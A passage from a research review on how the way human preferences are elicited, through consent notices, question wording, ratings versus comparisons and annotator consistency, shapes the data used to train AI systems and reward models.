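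Current policy scores low on these 26 people's weights, which is unsurprising because nobody designed it to maximise them. The participants came from academic communities, and another group could have produced different weights and a different score. The weights also summarise the participants' views only moderately well. When each participant answered ten further questions, the weights learned for that person predicted 76 percent of the answers, or 80 percent excluding questions the person considered too close to call. For the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing, language models that read the explanations predicted the answers no better than the weights did.

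The experiment shows that people can answer questions about outcomes and that a computer can turn the answers into a working policy. It doesn't show that the format changed the result, because none of the policies compared was built from the same people's choices between individual patients. Adding such a policy would be the most useful next test. If both sets of answers led to much the same policy, the distinction between means and ends would matter little in practice.

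The woman who wants equal shares could express that view by answering questions about outcomes, but only if the designers had included a relevant outcome. None of the six outcomes concerned age. The scoring formula also assumes that more of a good outcome is always better, so raising one group's transplant rate always raises the score, however high the rate already is. For her to express her view, the summary would need a separate line for the gap between old and young.

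Asking only about totals can also hide objections that a question about individuals would reveal. Someone might like a policy's overall results, then object on learning that it achieves them by passing over patients with a criminal record. People who want similar patients treated alike care about how the rule decides, which a table of averages doesn't show.

Flanigan and Si propose combining formats. A developer would first ask people to say in their own words how the rule should behave, and would translate each statement into a formula. People would then compare cases, and the learner would estimate from their choices how much each stated priority matters to them. If the woman had said at the start that she wanted equal shares, the developer would know that her mixed answers might not mean indifference to age. The developer would still have to ask her about whole rules, or about a series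 of patients, to find out how much equal shares mattered to her. The translation is also a weak point, because "equal shares" could mean equal numbers of kidneys, equal chances for each patient or equal years of life, and she may not have decided which.

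## People who know their choices will train an AI

Someone choosing which of two patients should get a kidney might choose differently after learning that a hospital's computer will copy the choice. What people know about how their answers will be used is part of the elicitation format, and it can change while the question and answer options stay the same. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments on how this knowledge affects people's choices.

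All five used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both get their share. If not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but in experiments responders tend to reject offers below about 30 percent of the total, giving up a little money and denying the proposer a lot more.

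### Turning down money to teach an AI

*Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an announcement from WashU, the researchers' university in St. Louis, reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) had already described two experiments with the same basic design. In one, 213 people played 24 rounds as the responder, with $10 to split in each. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The offers gave the responder $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. These participants also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" on every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

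Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than other participants did, but accepted fair offers about as often. Treiman and colleagues plot the acceptance rates without listing percentages, but their test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers. Whether an offer came from the AI or from a person made no detectable difference.

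Self-interest could explain this result, because a fairer AI would offer participants more when they met it in the later session, which paid three times as much. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told 107 people that only others would meet the AI they trained. Another 127 expected to meet it themselves, and 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the uninformed group, by about 0.69 standard deviations for people training the AI for others and 0.62 for people training it for themselves. The two training groups did not differ significantly. Both also rejected more fair offers this time, probably because they had become stricter about offers of $4.

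People were therefore willing to pay for a fairer AI that they would never encounter, but only a very small amount. The researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5 percent of what they had earned in that round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all twelve unfair offers lost about five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink or vanish with larger sums.

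How the rejections would change an AI depends on how it learns, which the researchers left open. Suppose a developer builds an AI proposer to keep as much money as possible, and uninformed responders accept $3 in 85 percent of cases and $4 in 95 percent. Offering $3 earns the AI 0.85 × $7 = $5.95 on average and offering $4 earns it 0.95 × $6 = $5.70, so it learns to offer $3. If responders who know about the training accept $3 only 75 percent of the time, that offer earns $5.25, and the AI learns to offer $4 instead. An AI that copied the responders would learn to turn down money. The 2023 paper covers only what people chose, not what an AI learned from them.

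### Feeling watched, and carrying on afterwards

The picture of the webcam may have made people feel watched, which often makes people behave better. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers removed the picture in a later experiment, and participants who were training an AI still gave up money to make the AI fairer. This weakens the explanation that people acted fairly because they felt watched, but doesn't rule it out. People who are told that an AI will learn from their choices know that those choices matter to somebody, and may guess what the researchers hope to see.

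The change also outlasted the training. Participants played again two or three days after a first session of about five minutes. The researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before kept playing as they had in the first session.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. But five minutes is a short time to form a habit, and a wish to be consistent could produce the same result, as it may have when people faced trolley dilemmas first in virtual reality and then in writing. Either way, developers can't learn how people ordinarily behave by telling former trainers that the training is over.

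### What a consent notice does to the data

Privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and to get people's explicit consent. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that a consent notice could change the data in several ways. People who agree may differ from people who refuse. Those who agree may also behave differently, either simply because they know about the training or only if they read how the AI will use their data.

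In the first of two experiments, again with the ultimatum game, the researchers varied whether participants could opt in to AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, the researchers compared brief and detailed notices. People spent about the same time on each, and their behaviour changed by about the same amount.

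Therefore, neither simply knowing about the training nor being asked for consent seems to have had much effect. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which put the information in the instructions and repeated a reminder on every round, so participants could hardly miss it. The effect of reading the notice is less certain, because participants in the first experiment chose whether to read it. People who care a lot about fairness may be more likely both to open a notice and to reject a bad offer.

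If reading the notice does change behaviour, a legal duty to disclose would give developers a mixture of data from users who had read it and users who hadn't. Suppose users reject 50 percent of unfair offers when they haven't read the notice and 70 percent when they have. If one user in ten reads it, the pooled rejection rate is 52 percent. If the company makes everyone read it, the rate is 70 percent. If the law required only a notice, the company would decide which of these rates the AI learned from when it designed the screen. It could at least record who had opened the notice and analyse the two groups separately.

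Refusals could matter more outside the laboratory. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports interviews about contributing data to AI. The interviewees said that many contributors don't know their data trains AI and wouldn't agree to it if they did. One interviewee insisted that her continued work on a platform should not count as consent. If the law gave such people a real choice, they would drop out of the data, and a model would learn only from those comfortable with contributing. Interviews can't show how many people would drop out, or whether their moral views differ from everyone else's.

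Some people adapt their behaviour to influence an algorithm even when no one has told them that it learns from their choices. In an online experiment for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants changed their behaviour when they believed it would get them better recommendations, and about 47 percent of users clearly described doing so on the platforms they use. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, in the article that Government Technology republished, that the idea for the ultimatum experiments came from her own habit of swiping quickly past videos so that an algorithm would show her fewer like them. On many online services, then, users may already be adapting their behaviour before any disclosure.

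### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

People who train an AI help decide how it will behave, much as its designers do. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people judge the decision about how an AI will behave by the same standards as the act. They gave 1,002 US adults a version of the trolley dilemma in which four miners are trapped on a runaway train that is about to hit a wall. Someone can divert the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

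Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stands at the switch, and in the second, an advanced repair robot does. The third adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. The fourth also mentions the engineers, but asks about their decision instead of the robot's. Participants said whether it was permissible to divert the train (or, in the fourth version, to program the robot to divert it), and whether the repairman, robot or engineers should do so. The last column below gives the Bradley–Terry score of "should" minus that of "should not".

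| Participants judged | Permissible | Should do it | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| The robot | 71.1% | 78.7% | 1.31 |
| The robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| The engineers who program it | 62.9% | 65.3% | 0.63 |

Answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. Fewer people thought the engineers should program the robot to divert the train than thought the robot should divert it. This gap of 13.4 percentage points is the firmest result (p = .001). The gap of 7.8 points between the engineers and the repairman could more easily be due to chance (p = .058). A majority favoured the sacrifice in every version, so a reward model trained on any of them would rank it first, but the margin would be about half as large with the engineers as with the robot alone.

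Chen and Xie describe the judgments about the engineers as more deontological. Participants also explained their answers in a sentence or two. A language model classified 26.7 percent of the explanations as deontological when the question was about the engineers, compared with 17.3 percent when it was about the robot alone. Most explanations in every version still appealed to the number of lives. Chen and Xie treat this analysis of the explanations as exploratory.

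The engineers' decision may seem worse than a repairman's because it sets a policy for every train that follows, rather than making a tragic exception for one. Or people may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. That objection appeared in 12.4 percent of participants' explanations when the description of the robot mentioned its engineers, and in 7.6 percent when it didn't. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities, but it could help to add a fifth version in which the company writes a standing instruction for its human repairmen. If approval fell as far as it did for the engineers, people would be objecting to the policy, not the machine.

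### A distortion or a better answer

Treiman and colleagues see the change in the ultimatum game as a problem for developers, who assume that people's choices are unbiased evidence of their preferences. The worry is justified when an AI has to predict what people do. Treiman's example is a self-driving car in St. Louis, where drivers often drive through short yellow lights. If people drive more carefully because they know a car is learning from them, the car may learn to stop where other drivers expect it to keep going.

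But a developer often wants to know how the AI should behave, which is a different question. Someone who takes $2 in an ordinary game is deciding only about $2. Once that choice trains an AI, it also affects the offers that other people will get. People who reject the $2 may therefore be giving the developer a better answer than people who didn't know they were training an AI. Both answers can be sincere, just as someone can sincerely approve of a car they would not buy. Similarly, a question that mentions a robot's engineers adds a relevant fact, because every real robot has designers, although the word "company" could also make people suspicious of the company's motives.

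People kept rejecting low offers after they stopped teaching the AI, which counts against the more favourable reading. If they had rejected those offers only to teach the AI, they should have gone back to accepting them, unless the first session had changed their minds about what was fair. The consent experiments are evidence for the favourable reading, since the people whose behaviour changed were those who had read how the AI would use their choices.

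Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, had participants train an AI responder that would later answer either their own proposals or other participants'. Anyone who expected to face the AI and wanted to make money should have accepted low offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers too. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues infer that they relied more on intuition than deliberation. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to refuse unfair offers would have done the same, so the result is better evidence that money wasn't participants' only motive than that they didn't deliberate. The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 studies about their motives, and Kool conceded in WashU's announcement that they "could just be taking the easy way out".

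People who know they are training an AI may also give answers that reflect neither what they normally do nor what they think is right. A person who wants the AI to offer $4, but expects other trainers to settle for $2, might reject $5 to pull the average up. Others may want to cause trouble. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages.

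Researchers could test whether people are answering the developer's question by telling some participants that the AI will predict how people respond to offers, and others that it will make offers to real people. Participants who have the purpose in mind should play as usual for the first AI and more strictly for the second. If both groups are equally strict, the mere mention of training is probably affecting them. Repeating the experiment with offers worth several dollars would show whether participants still want a fair AI when it costs them something.

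People who change their choices because they know they are training an AI might still regret what they taught it. To find out, researchers could train one AI on choices by people who knew about the training and another on choices by people who did not. A new group would interact with both AIs, without knowing which was which, and then say which one should make offers to strangers. If the group preferred the AI trained on the informed people's choices, it would be hard to keep calling those choices a distortion.

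## Ratings, comparisons and the wording of the question

Annotators at AI companies usually judge text written by a model, and the developer decides how to ask for those judgments. Annotators can rate each answer separately, for example from 1 to 7, or make pairwise comparisons, choosing the better of two answers. In graded comparisons, they also say whether one answer is slightly or much better than the other.

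Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, and the chatbot writes three answers. An annotator finds A thoughtful, B almost as good, and C cruel. Each format records only part of that opinion:

| Format | What the annotator enters | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A 6, B 6, C 2 | A is slightly better than B |
| Pairwise comparisons | A beats B, A beats C, B beats C | A and B are close, C is far behind, and two of the three are good |
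| Graded comparisons | A slightly better than B, both much better than C | Two of the three are good |

Developers have often reduced graded comparisons to wins and losses, which leaves no more information than pairwise comparisons provide. If many annotators judge each pair, their votes recover some of the missing information about how far apart the answers are. When B is slightly worse than A and C is much worse, a few people will prefer B to A, but hardly anyone will prefer C to A.

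Ratings have a different weakness, because people don't all use the scale the same way. If a strict annotator gives A a 5 and a lenient one gives B a 6, B scores higher even if both would prefer A.

### The same answers, rated and compared

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same verdicts. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 requests. Human annotators and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, with "equal" as a third option. In both tasks, they were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment.

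The researchers then turned each pair of ratings into a verdict. The answer with the higher rating won, and equal ratings counted as a tie. These verdicts matched the direct comparisons in only 40.6 percent of 500 pairs for humans and 42 percent of about 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Unrelated verdicts with the same shares of wins and ties would have matched about 33 percent of the time for humans and 38 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the two formats agreed only slightly more often than chance.

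In most of the mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which happened in 45 percent of the human pairs. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2 percent of pairs for humans and 8.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But when both formats gave a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time for humans and slightly more often for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Format may not be the main cause of the human mismatches. Bansal and colleagues also found that one annotator's comparison agreed with the majority of three others 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit given when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the human ratings and comparisons agreed 63 percent of the time. Changing the format therefore seems to have changed the verdicts about as much as changing the annotator did. Differences between annotators can't explain the mismatches for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave all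 of its own verdicts, though a language model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions.

The mismatched pairs tended to be close in quality, like the pairs of kidney patients on which people wavered. Bansal and colleagues also think each format draws attention to different qualities. They report that people rated dense answers higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. In one of their own examples, however, the annotators who compared two answers chose the denser one because the other was dull, while those who rated the answers marked it down for being dense. The formats may well change what people notice, but not in a consistent direction.

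### A test that favours its own format

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They used judgments from GPT-3.5 Turbo for both because they had too few from humans. They dropped the "equal" verdicts, which made up 47 percent of the comparisons, because the comparison model could not use them.

Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human judges then compared the selected answers with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points higher the win rate was for each reward model's selections than for randomly selected Alpaca answers.

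| Training data for the reward model | Gain when humans compared answers | Gain when humans rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

A developer who tested the two models with comparisons would conclude that comparisons make much better training data, but one who tested them with ratings would see no real difference, since a gap of 0.7 points is too small to mean much with 553 requests. Bansal and colleagues say that each model does better when the test uses the format it was trained on. The results support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the model trained on comparisons had a clear lead only when tested with comparisons. Testing the finished models can't show which format is better for training unless the developer has already decided which format to trust for the test.

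In this experiment, the format changed the verdicts, the reward model and the chatbot's answers, but it did so with an AI annotator, not human ones.

### AI judges that see one answer or two

Developers use AI annotators in training and testing. An annotator that scores one answer at a time is called a pointwise judge, and one that compares two answers is called a pairwise judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes growing interest in pairwise judges for evaluating models and for training them on AI feedback.

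Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily style sways AI judges when they compare answers and when they score them separately. They took pairs of chatbot answers and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing its content. The rewriting reversed about 35 percent of verdicts in comparisons, but only about 9 percent in separate scoring. The four judges were open models, two small and two large, and size made little difference.

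One possible reason is that a comparison pushes the judge to find a difference. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used requests with formatting rules, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When two answers followed the rules equally well, judges scoring them separately gave both the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time. Judges comparing them directly called a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time, although the instructions allowed ties.

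The pointwise judges reliably gave a higher score to an answer that followed the rules than to one that broke them, even when the rule-breaking answer sounded more assertive. So they were not hard to sway simply because they gave nearly everything the same score, which would have made them useless. The pairwise judges became much less accurate when the worse answer sounded assertive, especially if it broke only one or two of its three rules.

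A program can count paragraphs, so Tripathi and colleagues knew which verdicts were wrong. Moral judgments are harder to check. A judge should consider the tone of a reply to a grieving user, for example, so a verdict that changes with the tone may be correct.

According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pointwise judges agree less with humans than pairwise judges do, because they have no second answer to compare with the first, and they are easier to fool with answers written to exploit them. The same paper notes that wordiness and tone sway human judges more in comparisons too, so the results for AI judges may partly carry over to people. Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, which developers usually handle by asking twice with the order swapped. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports the same position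 bias in AI judges that work from a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Comparisons can also be inconsistent. When Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models compare answers, the models preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 8 to 11 percent of cases. To rank 64 answers safely, a developer therefore has to collect all 2,016 comparisons instead of 64 scores.

### Good outcomes and good decisions

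In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied both human answers and what a machine learned from them. They used a simple game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. The van incurs a small penalty for every move, gains a point for a coin, gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. The researchers taught participants these rewards, then showed them pairs of short paths and asked which was better. A learning program had to infer the rewards from those answers alone. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could check whether a van that followed the learned ones would play well.

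Such a program needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people turn what they value into comparisons. The most common one uses partial return, the sum of the rewards that the van collects along the path. An alternative uses regret, which measures how far the van's decisions fell short of the best ones available. When moves have predictable results,

regret = best total possible from the start − (points collected so far + best total still possible from the end of the path)

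Suppose two vans start five moves from the destination, every move costs one point, and each coin can be collected only once. Van A drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −1. Van B drives three moves towards the destination and finds no coins, for a partial return of −3. From their new positions, A can still earn 42 points and B can earn 48. The best possible total from the start was 45, so A's regret is 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 and B's is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0.

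Both preference models put the difference between the paths into the Bradley–Terry formula. The partial return model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88 percent. The regret model predicts that they will prefer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 98 percent.

If people judge by regret but the program assumes partial return, it will misread even sincere and careful answers. It might infer from a preference for B that coins are bad. Knox et al. (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed the regret model and found that the choice between the two models affects what a program learns. Most researchers respond to such a mismatch by seeking a preference model that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer so that their answers would fit the model.

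### Three ways to change the answers

In the first experiment, the researchers showed participants each path's partial return or regret next to the path, without telling them to use the number. This tested whether the approach could work in principle, since a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the rewards and wouldn't need to ask anyone.

In the second, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and answer accordingly, using practice with feedback. They also changed the final question to match, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?", so the effect of the training includes the effect of the new question.

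The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published an expanded version in 2026 with two more experiments. In one, people trained on the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards. In the other, the grid had tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers also tried to steer people in this second experiment towards a third preference model, the change in expected return, which reflects luck as well as decisions.

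The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the researchers' target preference model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence. The last column shows whether the program learned better rewards from the influenced group's answers.

| Method | Target | Agreement with target | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
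| Showing the number | Regret | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
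| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing people the numbers and training them both had large effects. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only the question about immediate outcomes significantly shifted answers towards its target. In most of the control groups, answers already fitted regret much better than partial return, which left less room to move people towards regret. Partial return, the usual assumption in RLHF, was therefore a poor description of how these people answered a plain question about what they preferred.

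The tunnel experiment shows that a new wording can have an effect its designers did not intend. The researchers wrote "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it earned. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret.

### Why better-fitting answers taught the wrong rewards

The researchers expected the program to learn better rewards from answers that were closer to a preference model. Training people to use partial return changed their answers as planned, but the program learned worse rewards from those answers than from the control group's.

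Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced this to the paths that people compared. In most pairs, both paths had three moves. If the program adds two points to the reward for every move, both totals rise by six and the difference stays the same, so the comparisons can't show whether a move loses a point or earns one. If the program wrongly learns that moving earns points, the van may drive around forever and never deliver anything. Pairs in which one path ends early can show which is right, because the extra points raise the longer path's total more, but only 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind.

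To test this explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one path reached the destination early, with answers calculated from the true rewards. The program then learned much better rewards under the partial return model. Adding the pairs made little difference under the regret model, which doesn't have this problem, so the improvement probably wasn't just a general benefit of 50 perfect answers. The explanation is therefore probably right, at least in part. A developer can succeed in changing how people answer and still train a worse model if the cases don't suit the formula.

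In the space game, by contrast, training people to use regret did not detectably change how well their answers fitted the regret model, yet the program learned better rewards from them. Either the answers improved in a way the measure missed, or the better rewards were due to chance. The groups that received training or a new question had only nine or ten people each, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by looking at performance curves, without a statistical test. They also excluded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of the 60 in the first question experiment.

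Even so, this is rare direct evidence from human answers for the second link of the chain. Nine people answered one question, nine others answered a different question about the same paths, and the program learned different rewards from the two groups. The researchers caution that most RLHF for language models concerns single replies, where the difference between the preference models largely disappears. They expect the difference to matter more when people judge long tasks with many steps.

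### Influence over answers or over values

Teaching annotators how to answer seems very close to teaching them what to value. If a company trains them to give answers that fit its algorithm, the resulting model may reflect the company's assumptions more than the annotators' own judgment.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their training changes how people express their values, not the values themselves. On this view, it is like asking people to report temperatures in Celsius because the program reads every number as Celsius. The request changes the number people give for the same temperature. The researchers also considered whether the training had only taught people more about the game's rewards. If it had, the best-informed group's answers should have fitted both preference models best. In the main experiments, each group's answers instead best fitted the preference model its training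 targeted.

A survey after the training gives the reply some support. People rated their agreement with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for the rule of picking the higher score so far and 6.3 for the regret rule, yet both groups followed their rule about 75 percent of the time. People can evidently apply a rule they only half accept, so following it doesn't prove that their values have changed.

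But the researchers provided the rewards in the game, and nobody had a personal stake in the price of a coin, so the experiments couldn't show whether such training would change people's moral values. If people construct moral preferences while answering, they may have no fixed values that would stay the same through the training. The influence could also last, as it did when people who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game were still rejecting low offers days later.

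In ethics, the choice between the two preference models can be a moral question. For example, one AI agent might delete a customer's old files without making a backup, and nothing goes wrong, while another makes the backup first and finishes later. An annotator who judges the immediate outcome may prefer the first agent, and one who judges the decision will probably prefer the second. People disagree about how much weight outcomes deserve, so a company that trains its annotators to use one standard has settled part of that disagreement for them. The comparison with Celsius fails here because the two questions measure different things.

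Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could collect judgments of both outcomes and decisions, and keep the two separate. In their lottery example, winning is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was a mistake. A program could learn both facts if each answer were labeled with the question people had been asked. Without those labels, it might wrongly infer that people's views on lotteries are inconsistent.

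## Chat annotators asked the same thing twice

In the delivery game, people gave different answers because the researchers asked them different questions, but annotators can also contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that RLHF takes annotators' preferences for granted, looked for such contradictions in two public datasets.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people chatted with language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see, according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same people. For the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

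### The same text, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. By that standard, 19.9 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

Some of the contradictions are extreme. One PRISM annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a reworded request about manipulating the boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

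The overall rates are less convincing than these examples. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical replies. Nearly all the others involved different replies to the same prompt, and an annotator may have had good reason to prefer one. An appendix gives a PRISM rate of 54.9 percent for a much larger pool of pairs, without explaining the difference. PRISM showed people up to four replies to an opening prompt, so the larger pool may consist mostly of different replies.

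The PluriHarms rate of 35.7 percent comes from 673 observations of seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, one request was worse than the other, such as one that asked for a more graphic story about children abusing a cat. In 106 of the 240 cases counted in the rate, the annotator had simply given the worse request a higher score.

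On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7 percent of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. Even these pairs may not be quite equivalent, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and their final set could include two versions of the same request. A small difference in score might therefore be correct, but a difference of 100 points is very unlikely to be.

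A better way to measure how often annotators change their minds is to have them repeat comparisons without seeing their first answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, about what you would expect if everyone picked their usual favourite 80 percent of the time. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases.

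Annotators may be more consistent when they describe texts than when they choose which one they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating changed by more than one point. But one point is a quarter of the scale's range, so this is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds.

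### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given different scores to exactly the same reply from the same model. They sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no real view but has to answer | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
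| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

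The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that on many policy issues, many people's answers bore almost no relation to those they had given months before. They seemed to be answering without having an opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each kind differently. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, fix tasks that produce artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

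The table can't show how common each kind is among annotations in general, because all 44 cases were chosen for having scores at least 15 points apart. The sorting also depends heavily on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the type of content strongly predicted the kind of response, and that all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and other small talk were non-attitudes. But they had used the type of content to help classify the responses, reasoning that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting.

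The greeting's scores could have another explanation. PRISM showed several replies to an opening prompt at once, so the annotator may have scored each reply relative to the others. A plain greeting could get 100 next to three stiff ones and 10 next to a wittier one. The annotator would still have a real preference, but the scores would vary because the format encouraged comparison.

Repeating a question also doesn't show whether annotators interpret it the same way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answer each time they're asked, and a developer would mistake their disagreement about the word for a disagreement about values.

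### Removing the inconsistent annotators

To see whether inconsistency affects training data, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for the PluriHarms annotators. They compared the spread of each person's harm ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of random selections of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means ratings within a theme varied as much as ratings picked at random.

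They then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether each request was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out the annotators with high ratios flipped the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. But in their appendix, using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11 percent, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7 percent, so the 18.6 percent figure may combine them.

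On either count, the choice of annotators matters for a noticeable share of requests. It is less clear whether the filtered verdicts are better. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others makes the panel stricter. The ratio may also make careful people look inconsistent. The prompts in PluriHarms range from mild to serious by design, so someone who separates the mild privacy requests from the serious ones will have widely spread ratings within that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

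### Choices secretly swapped

Annotators with firm preferences should notice when somebody reverses their answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, a new page showed the reply they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, as if they had picked it.

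The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. Psychologists call the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped choice blindness. In the original experiment, people choosing between photographs of faces noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

The participants' explanations suggest that many hadn't changed their minds. In 42 cases, or 21 percent, the explanation fitted the swapped reply. One person praised a swapped reply as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet. But in 69 cases the explanation fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Nine people who had raised no objection described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet.

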